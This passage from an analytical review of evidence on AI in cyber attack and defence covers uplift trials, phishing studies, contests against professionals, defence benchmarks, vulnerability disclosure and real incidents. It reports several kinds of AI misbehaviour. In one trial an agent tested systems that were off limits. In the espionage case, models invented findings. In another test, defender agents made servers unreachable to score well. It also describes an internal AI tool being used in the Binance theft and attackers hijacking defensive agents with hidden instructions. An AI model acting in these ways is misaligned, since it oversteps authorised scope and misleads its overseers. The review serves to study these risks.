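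The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people basic skills or the motivation to carry on, more than it improved their work throughout. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, although these differences weren't significant either. The figures leave out everyone who failed, so they don't show how much AI would speed up a typical novice. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on, and novices might have done better with a model that never refused.

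The newest trial found a much larger effect when people had an agent that could run tools itself. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running a DeepSeek model that rarely refused such work. Everyone had eight hours on a copy of the same network. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

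| | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a flaw on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher and had more findings, which would very rarely happen by chance. Still, the highest score, 158, came from someone without AI. AI also seems to have made people's methods more alike. Of the 13 AI users who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application, while two people without AI got in by a route that no AI user managed to exploit.

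Yu and colleagues argue that people and AI together got further than either could alone. The comparison with people working alone is convincing, but the comparison with the AI agent working alone rests on one run. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to reach the internal network, so one failure by the agent is weak evidence that it couldn't have succeeded on another try. The session records do show how a person can help. When the AI reported that it had run out of options, one participant told it to keep looking and it got in, while another accepted a similar report and stopped.

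The extra findings also came with more errors. Experts rejected about 26% of the findings submitted by AI users and about 19% of those submitted by people without AI. AI users made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by people without AI, though four participants were responsible for 87% of those attempts. Criminals have no permitted scope, so the out-of-scope attempts matter mainly to companies that hire testers.

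### Who gains most, and for how long

It is unclear whether AI helps beginners or experts more. RAND's estimates suggest that it helps novices more. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the opposite, based on a Hack The Box competition between 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Teams using AI completed up to 1.4 times more tasks overall, and elite teams using it completed up to 4.1 times more than elite teams without it, but less-skilled teams did worse with AI. However, Hack The Box didn't assign AI at random, so the elite teams that chose it may already have been better than those that didn't. RAND's design is stronger, but its result is too uncertain to settle the question.

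How much AI helps people may depend partly on how much they have to do themselves. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people using an AI assistant in a 24-hour hacking contest at a university. Vague requests and missing context often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. An agent that chooses its own steps needs less input from its user, which should help beginners in particular.

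RAND's follow-up supports this. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two models available in April 2026. With simple instructions that required no security knowledge, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had had eight hours. One model's run was easier because it used progress another had left on a target, but this doesn't change the overall finding.

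Trials with human participants can quickly go out of date. Sperisen and colleagues published a report that superseded one trial only four weeks after it. Trials take months because researchers have to recruit people, supervise them and check their work, while a new model can attempt the same tasks in an afternoon. They are also expensive. Yu and colleagues paid for 320 hours of testing, and their experts then had to judge 550 reported findings. By the time a trial shows no significant uplift, the models it studied may be a generation old. The result is then a poor guide to current risk, though it can still show where people get stuck.

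### AI-written phishing

A realistic phishing experiment needs participants who don't know they are being tested, which makes consent difficult. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and explained the real purpose afterwards. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of message and recorded who clicked on the link.

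*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 7,741 people, run as part of a university's phishing-awareness training.

| Message | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |
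| Written by people for their targets | 54% | 24.2% |

In both experiments, AI-personalised messages worked much better than generic ones, but the results differ on whether AI matches human writers. With about 25 people per group, the 54% for AI in the first experiment is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 72%, so AI could have been considerably better or worse than the experts. In addition, the experts wrote a single message for their whole group, while the AI wrote one for each person.

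The second experiment's result is clearer, but it applies only to the systems tested. The hand-written messages went to only 100 people, according to the security company Phishing Tackle, but even the low end of the plausible range for their click rate, about 17%, is well above the 10% for the AI's messages. Czybik and colleagues used only open-weight models on their own computers and didn't try to maximize their performance, so they regard their result as a lower bound, and a stronger model might do as well as the hand-written messages.

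Some evidence suggests that AI has become better at phishing over time. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models (2024)*, an earlier experiment by Heiding's group with 112 people, found click rates of 30–44% for GPT-4's messages and 69–79% for messages that people wrote using a set method. In the group's next experiment, the AI rate was higher but the human rate was lower, so the people and messages must have differed too. SecurityWeek reports that in tests by the security company Hoxhunt, AI went from 31% less effective than human experts in 2023 to 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells protection against phishing, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

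AI can increase the harm without being as persuasive as people. Czybik and colleagues estimate a cost of 3 cents per message, so at a 10% click rate each click would cost about 30 cents. In a small timing exercise, Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write each message by hand. At a 24.2% click rate, that would mean more than two hours of work per click.

The click rates don't transfer easily to other settings. Heiding's participants had signed up for a study and were expecting emails, which probably made them more trusting. But only 60 of the 101 showed any activity during the experiment, so some may never have seen the message. The larger experiment is closer to ordinary office life, but it covers only one university. A click also doesn't mean that an attack has succeeded, since the person may notice the deception on the next page or other security measures may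 stop it.

Some researchers avoid deception. *Engineered Persuasion (2026)* describes a survey in which participants knew that the messages were simulated and said what they would do with each one. This design is easier to justify ethically and lets researchers ask participants for their reasons, but people looking for a trick are likely to be more careful than people clearing a full inbox.

### Contests with professionals

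*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, also built a scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs others working in parallel. Each professional received $2,000 for up to ten hours' work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

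The score added up points for every vulnerability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i (T_i + W_i)$$

Here $W_i$ runs from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one, and $T_i$ measures technical difficulty. $T_i$ equals $D_i + E_i$ for a flaw the tester exploited and $D_i - 0.2E_i$ for one the tester only confirmed, where $D_i$ is the difficulty of finding the flaw and $E_i$ is the difficulty of exploiting it. The formula gives difficult work more weight than an ordinary client would, and it does not penalize false reports.

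| Place (of 15) | Entrant | Score | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 111.4 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 90.0 | 8 of 8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |

The best version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would have come second on seriousness alone and third on difficulty alone. But two of its 11 reports were false, while eight of the professionals made no false reports. In a real job, the client would have had to investigate ARTEMIS's false reports.

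Lin and colleagues compare a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional, a figure based on average American salaries. But the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them.

GPT-5's results also varied with the scaffold. It scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, though the two scaffolds solved almost the same share of Cybench's puzzles, 48.6% and 45.9%. The choice of scaffold can evidently matter much more on a large network, where the system has to organise its own work, than on short puzzles. Two other scaffolds found nothing because their models refused the task.

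ARTEMIS missed some flaws for reasons unrelated to security knowledge. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS couldn't do well. However, ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server that the professionals' browsers wouldn't open. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was knowing where to look.

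AI has also placed near the top of newer contests without winning. In the university competition that Tang and colleagues studied, the best autonomous agent would have finished second, at a cost of $96. Its opponents were mostly students, and the 17 challenges were new, which rules out contamination. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that teams with AI were faster in Hack The Box's tests, but the top human team solved more challenges. These results concern the best people, whom most organisations can't hire. For an organisation choosing between an AI system and an average tester, the nine professionals who ranked below ARTEMIS are more relevant than the one who ranked above it.

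None of these contests tested whether AI could avoid detection. The university's IT staff knew about the ARTEMIS test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks and a determined attacker may spend months. More time might favour the professionals, who can build on what they learn about a network, or the agents, which don't get tired.

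Lin and colleagues had only ten professionals, too few for meaningful statistical tests. Nobody can simply repeat the contest with a newer model, because the university fixed the flaws before the results came out. The researchers hope to build copies of networks like the university's so that later systems can be tested on the same problems the professionals faced.

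## Tests of how well AI defends

A test of defence has to check at least two things, while a test of attack can usually check just one, such as whether the system captured the flag. A repair must remove a flaw without breaking the program, and a monitoring tool must catch attacks without flooding staff with false alarms. A test that checked only whether attacks were stopped or detected would pass a system that switched the server off or raised an alarm at every event.

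An evaluator typically tests a repair by repeating the original attack and then checking that the program still works, but a faulty patch can pass both checks. It may block that one attack and leave the flaw open to a slightly different one, or it may break a feature that the checks don't cover. People make the same mistakes, and 18 of their incomplete patches came to light during the work on CyberGym.

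### Why most alarms can be false

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is another name for recall, the share of attacks that it flags. The other is the false alarm rate:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless events flagged}}{\text{all harmless events}}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks, wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and watches 10,000 events:

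| Attacks among the events | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in every row. When only 10 events are attacks, it still raises about 100 false alarms, because it flags 1% of the harmless events. Catching the tenth attack would barely help, since only 10 of 110 alarms would then be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, making 9 of 19 alarms real. A test with many attacks can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it would be on a network where attacks are rare.

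### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested systems that find and repair software flaws with no human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the results, calls it the largest such competition so far. For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of open-source code. Because they knew the total, they could calculate what share of them the systems missed, which is impossible with the flaws in ordinary software.

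The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives these as 77% and 61%, but DARPA's results page gives 86% and 68%. The higher figures fit a total of 63, the number of challenges given in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* by ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest. On either count, the systems had improved a lot since the semifinal in August 2024, when teams found 37% and repaired 25%.

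These totals include every flaw that at least one of the seven teams found, so a company running just one of the systems would probably have found fewer.

The average repair took 45 minutes. The cost per successful task was about $152, but a task could be demonstrating a flaw, assessing a bug report or writing a patch, so that isn't the cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they repaired. That overstates the cost of a repair because it includes all the searching and seven teams working on the same code.

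The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C. They produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java. DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for continuing the work on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

### Repair with an opponent

In the AI Cyber Challenge, nobody attacked the software while it was being repaired. Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose PACEbench tests how well AI attacks, also ran an experiment in which an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns for five rounds. The attacker broke into a web application and wrote a report naming the faulty file and the cause. The defender used the report to write a patch, restarted the application and checked that it still worked. If the patch failed, the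 defender had up to three more tries.

A defence counted as successful only if the attack failed and the service still ran. The defender succeeded in 80% of cases by the third round and 90% by the fifth, and it never broke the service. In a comparison system where the agents cooperated, up to 60% of cases ended with the attack blocked but the service broken. These cases would have counted as successes if the score were based only on blocked attacks.

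Liu and colleagues attribute the result to pressure from an opponent. But the attacker's report may explain much of it, because it gave the defender the location of the flaw, and real intruders don't supply such a report. The researchers also don't say how many test cases there were, so the 90% could be nine cases out of ten.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, scored detection, break-in and repair on the same machines. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box between two teams with identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent attacking the opponent's machine and another defending its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full control of its machine, while the attacker knew only the target's network address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points when their services went down.

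| Outcome | Share of 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Attacker got in | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and the attacker never got in | 15.2% |

In the first two rows, defence looks clearly easier than attack, but the defender's lead disappears once it also has to keep the services running. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sides under the stricter definitions. However, there were only 46 attempts, so the attacker's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%, and the defender's, with services kept running, from 14% to 38%. The test could therefore have missed a real advantage for either side.

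The definition of success matters even more than the table suggests. Attackers never got into 33 of the 46 machines, which is a 72% success rate for the defence if only break-ins count. But often the attacker simply failed, and under the strictest definition that counts as a success only if the defender also repaired something. Captured flags decided only three of the 11 matches with a winner, and uptime decided the other eight.

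### Monitoring and incident response

Most of a security team's alerts are harmless, and someone has to decide which to close and which to investigate. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested AI agents on this job with 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. They replayed four days of recorded network activity through real monitoring software. For each alert, the agent had to search the surrounding records and then close it or pass it to an analyst.

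Agents built to five standard designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. They tended to treat an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. When their searches found no records, agents with four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the real attacks. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. With one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

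Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks. Its published scores imply about 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts, a rate of 1.2%. Almost one in five alerts in the test came from an attack. If only one in 1,000 did, the same error rates would mean that about one in 13 of the alerts passed to analysts was real.

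AIDA's result is also less impressive than it looks. Two detection rules, both about failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that flagged every alert from those two rules would have caught more attacks than AIDA, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and the filter would do badly on a website where ordinary visitors also cause failed requests. Still, the sample contains only five alerts from other attack activity, and the researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. The failures of the five standard designs are probably the more useful finding.

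Some tests are much smaller. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an AI agent got perfect scores when sorting six invented alerts, while fixed rules detected 75% of the attacks. With so few alerts, that is a difference of only one attack.

Once an alert turns out to be real, defenders have to work out what happened. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tests this with 794 cases based on 129 patterns from real incidents. The researchers re-created these patterns in cloud systems to produce authentic logs. An agent can seem to investigate by merely restating the alert, so it gets credit only if it finds concrete evidence beyond the alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compares 11 models on incident analysis and alert sorting, giving each the command-line tools that a human investigator would use. It also measures how consistent the models are, which matters because an organisation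 may face a particular incident only once.

These tests use recordings or simulations of past attacks, so the attacker can't react. In Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, by contrast, an AI attacker and AI defenders were active on the same simulated networks. With Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides, the attacker captured these numbers of flags in an hour:

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
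|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender in control of the whole network cost less than $3 in either case. But on the larger network, the defenders that stopped every attack did so by making every server unreachable. They lost no points for this because the score was based only on flags, but they would have lost points in the Hack The Box matches.

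On a more realistic company network, the defender, given administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start, cut the number of machines the attacker took over by 45%. A smaller model, alias2-mini, spotted the attacker in a tenth of the time on the same network. But it then failed to change the passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. A test of detection speed alone would have ranked the smaller model first.

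### Project Glasswing and real repairs

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often unpaid. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix quietly in their own products don't appear in the public record.

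On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without the outside review.

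*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a much harsher count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Garrity found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. He adds in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that in the two months to November, Anthropic's total of possible flaws rose by almost 12,000, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he traced to Anthropic.

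Both counts of fixes are accurate. According to Cornelißen, the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, even if they never answered the report, while the 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed". The percentage fixed depends just as much on which total is used. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all the possible flaws, most of which nobody has checked or reported. The 629 patches are 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers, which is a fairer measure of repair but still low.

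Anthropic says few flaws have been patched because people can't review findings as fast as its models produce them, and because patches take a long time to write. The trend gives this some support. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to totals quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). That share has since doubled, although the number of reports has more than tripled. But delay can't explain all the unpatched reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. Some of them may have been duplicates, which Anthropic has since stopped counting.

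The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The figure also excludes findings that skipped the review. Since October, maintainers have been able to request unreviewed findings from Anthropic through a service called OSS Scanner, but checking them can be a lot of work. Curl's lead maintainer, who had been unimpressed by Mythos Preview in the spring, went through 34 such reports. He rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided.

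VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen notes, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. Garrity's point about exploitation is also ambiguous, since a low number could mean that the flaws were unimportant or that defenders fixed them in time. His criticism of the repair rate is stronger. An AI system in DARPA's contest could write a patch in 45 minutes, but in real projects a maintainer has to confirm the flaw, check that the patch breaks nothing and release it, and users then have to install it.

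More careful checking before reporting may help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project checked each flaw before reporting 120 of them to 15 open-source projects, and by its own account maintainers have fixed 80%. Close cooperation with developers also seems to help. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox during two weeks of work with the browser's developers, who rated 14 of them high-severity.

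Anthropic will nevertheless give maintainers less time from January 2027, normally publishing serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. Its reason, given in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), is that other people with AI are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret for three months no longer protects users. Anthropic also suggests a patch where it can and makes exceptions for software that is hard to update. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are also finding these flaws, but it doesn't increase the time maintainers have to work on them.

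### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The argument that AI favours attackers rests largely on attacks taking less money and effort than defence. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents needn't be expert hackers, because they can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost and most attempts can fail. Defenders can't accept failure so easily. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) adds that a model can take seconds to write a plausible but false bug report that an expert may need hours or days to check. Attackers could use such reports to exhaust maintainers, or hide new flaws in the patches they offer. They can also hijack AI defenders with hidden instructions.

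Defenders can read their own code, control their own machines and look for flaws before release, which gives them an advantage over attackers. One patch can protect every user who installs it, as with the Firefox repairs, while an attacker has to break into each target. The experiments with AI on both sides also don't show that attackers have an advantage. The defenders won easily when they controlled the whole network and didn't have to keep it usable.

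Attackers and defenders with equally capable AI may not benefit equally, because AI speeds up some stages of the work more than others. Suppose both sides need 30 days to find a certain flaw. Attackers then need 20 days to build an exploit, while defenders need 2 days to write a patch and 14 to test and install it. The patch is in place on day 46, four days before the exploit is ready. If AI makes finding, exploiting and patching ten times faster for both sides, but testing and installation still take 14 days, the exploit is ready on day 5 and the patch is not in place until day 17. Defenders would be ahead again if testing and installation also became ten times faster.

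The Glasswing figures suggest that finding vulnerabilities faster does not by itself remove the slow stages. The near future therefore looks better for attackers wherever organisations patch slowly, even if both sides have the same models. This is less worrying for online services that a company can update itself within hours.

Nobody has yet measured how an attacker and a defender with equal AI fare against each other on the same working network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues came closest, but their defenders could shut everything down without losing points. Balassone and colleagues penalised downtime, but their matches took place on single machines, lasted 15 minutes and used a model from 2025. Hack The Box has since closed the platform they used, so nobody can repeat those matches with newer models.

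## What attacks and incidents outside the laboratory show

Real attacks involve working networks, defenders who may react, and attackers who usually want money or secrets. They therefore show which abilities attackers find worth using. For example, a criminal with a stolen password doesn't need a browser exploit, even if a model could build one for $1,000.

Evidence from real attacks is also much messier than test results, partly because defenders can report only the attacks they notice. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC finding from March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But known attacks would probably look noisy anyway, because quiet ones are less likely to be noticed.

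It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. The victim sees commands and files, but not who or what wrote them. A developer can see what people do with its own models, but not what they do with a rival's or with an open-weight model run on their own machines. Many reports come from companies with an interest in how an attack is described. A developer may want to seem vigilant, a security firm has products to sell, and a victim would rather blame an exceptional attacker than an ordinary one.

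### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

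People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates from the pattern and pace of activity that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the activity reached several operations per second, far too fast for a person.

It isn't clear what the percentage measures. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, the AI spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing. People did only about 3–5% of the work in these examples if it is measured by time, but most of it if it is measured by decisions about whom to attack and what to steal. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the human share includes the work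 of building the software around the model, which may have been considerable.

Security critics doubted the account, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. There are good reasons for doubt. Anthropic's report contains no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same group or verify the account. It doesn't explain why a state-backed group would run a secret operation through an American company that monitors its users, when Chinese models were available. Anthropic also ends the report by urging security teams to adopt AI, which it sells.

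Other details make it unlikely that the report is only advertising. Anthropic says the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools. Independent analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski thought the novelty lay in the orchestration and volume.

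The campaign also shows that a model can be useful to attackers well before it can carry out a whole attack by itself, which tests of an AI working alone can miss. In March 2026 the NCSC reported that no public model had completed its realistic simulated attack on a company from start to finish. Months earlier, attackers using an older model had got into several real organisations. They succeeded because people made the main decisions and because they needed only a few attempts to work.

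### Attacks with AI in 2026

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that, for the first time, it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Criminals had planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google had high confidence that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit, based on signs in the code such as an invented severity score and textbook formatting (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The criminals' errors had probably interfered with the exploit, and the flaw now has a patch.

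Anthropic observed its model being used in the espionage campaign, whereas Google had to infer the use of AI from what the attackers produced. An invented severity score is good evidence that a model wrote part of the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to help write the code. Attackers can also remove such signs, so this method will mostly catch careless attackers.

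Google disclosed another case in September, in which AI sped up an attack already under way. According to a Korean lawyer's column, *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of login credentials in under six hours. A security team that reviews its alerts each morning could easily fail to notice such a short attack until it was over. In November the NCSC described faster, cheaper versions of familiar attacks, and this case fits that description better than the zero-day case does.

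### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. US authorities had previously linked the group to thefts that raise money for the North Korean government, according to Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

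Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises Binance's account of the theft, published on 3 November. The attackers compromised one engineer's computer in June. Binance noticed and replaced it, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and some colleagues did. In September they held fake job interviews with a second engineer, who downloaded an "assignment" that contained malicious software. On 20 October they used the second engineer's computer to access one of Binance's internal AI tools, and used that tool to compromise the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. Nine days later, they moved the money out in about four minutes.

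Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element was the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he calls every other step a classic technique and says "None of it required a model". Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The Korean column says the attackers probably used AI, because they got into such a well-protected exchange, but adds that nobody had confirmed this.

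Both Segal and Zhao have a stake in how the theft is explained. Segal's company makes a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, while Zhao's explanation makes the theft look less like Binance's fault. Segal's view fits the published facts better, since Binance doesn't describe the attackers using any AI of their own. But the attackers may have used AI even for steps that didn't require it, such as writing the interviewers' messages or some of the malware, and Binance might have had no way of knowing.

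The theft is a real example of agent hijacking if the attackers tricked the AI tool's model into misusing its access. If they instead used the tool just as the engineer could have, the main weakness was the tool's permissions, and conventional software with the same access might have been just as useful to them. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would make sense in either case. A test of how well AI attacks networks would not have revealed this risk, because the risk depended on what Binance allowed its own tool to do.

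Attackers are also exploiting flaws in AI products. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, 28 of them in AI products such as agents and tools for building models.

### Counting vulnerabilities and exploits

CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives a broader picture than a few prominent cases, which can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Glasswing accounts for only about 0.5% of the year's entries.

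VulnCheck puts the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit at a stable 1.4% or so. Garrity calculates the share for each half-year like this:

$$\text{exploited share} = \frac{\text{flaws newly known to be exploited}}{\text{flaws published in the same period}}$$

The two numbers can refer to different flaws, because attackers may exploit a flaw months or years after its publication.

If attackers exploited a constant 1.4% of published flaws, doubling the number published from 50,000 to 100,000 would double the number exploited from 700 to 1,400. The share has fallen, however, from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In that last half-year, the number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10%.

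That may have changed over the summer. The 495 exploited flaws were 1.4% of those published, so about 35,000 had been published by the end of June. If the share was still 1.4% when the total passed 100,000, attackers exploited about 900 more flaws in four and a half months. However, the November percentage may just repeat the earlier one. Google's figures also point to faster growth, with exploitations up almost 100% according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

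The evidence on whether flaws are being exploited faster is mixed. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But about 200 flaws became known as exploited within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025. Of the 495 exploited flaws, 116 (23%) showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. Many of these would have been exploited even if defenders had patched within hours of publication.

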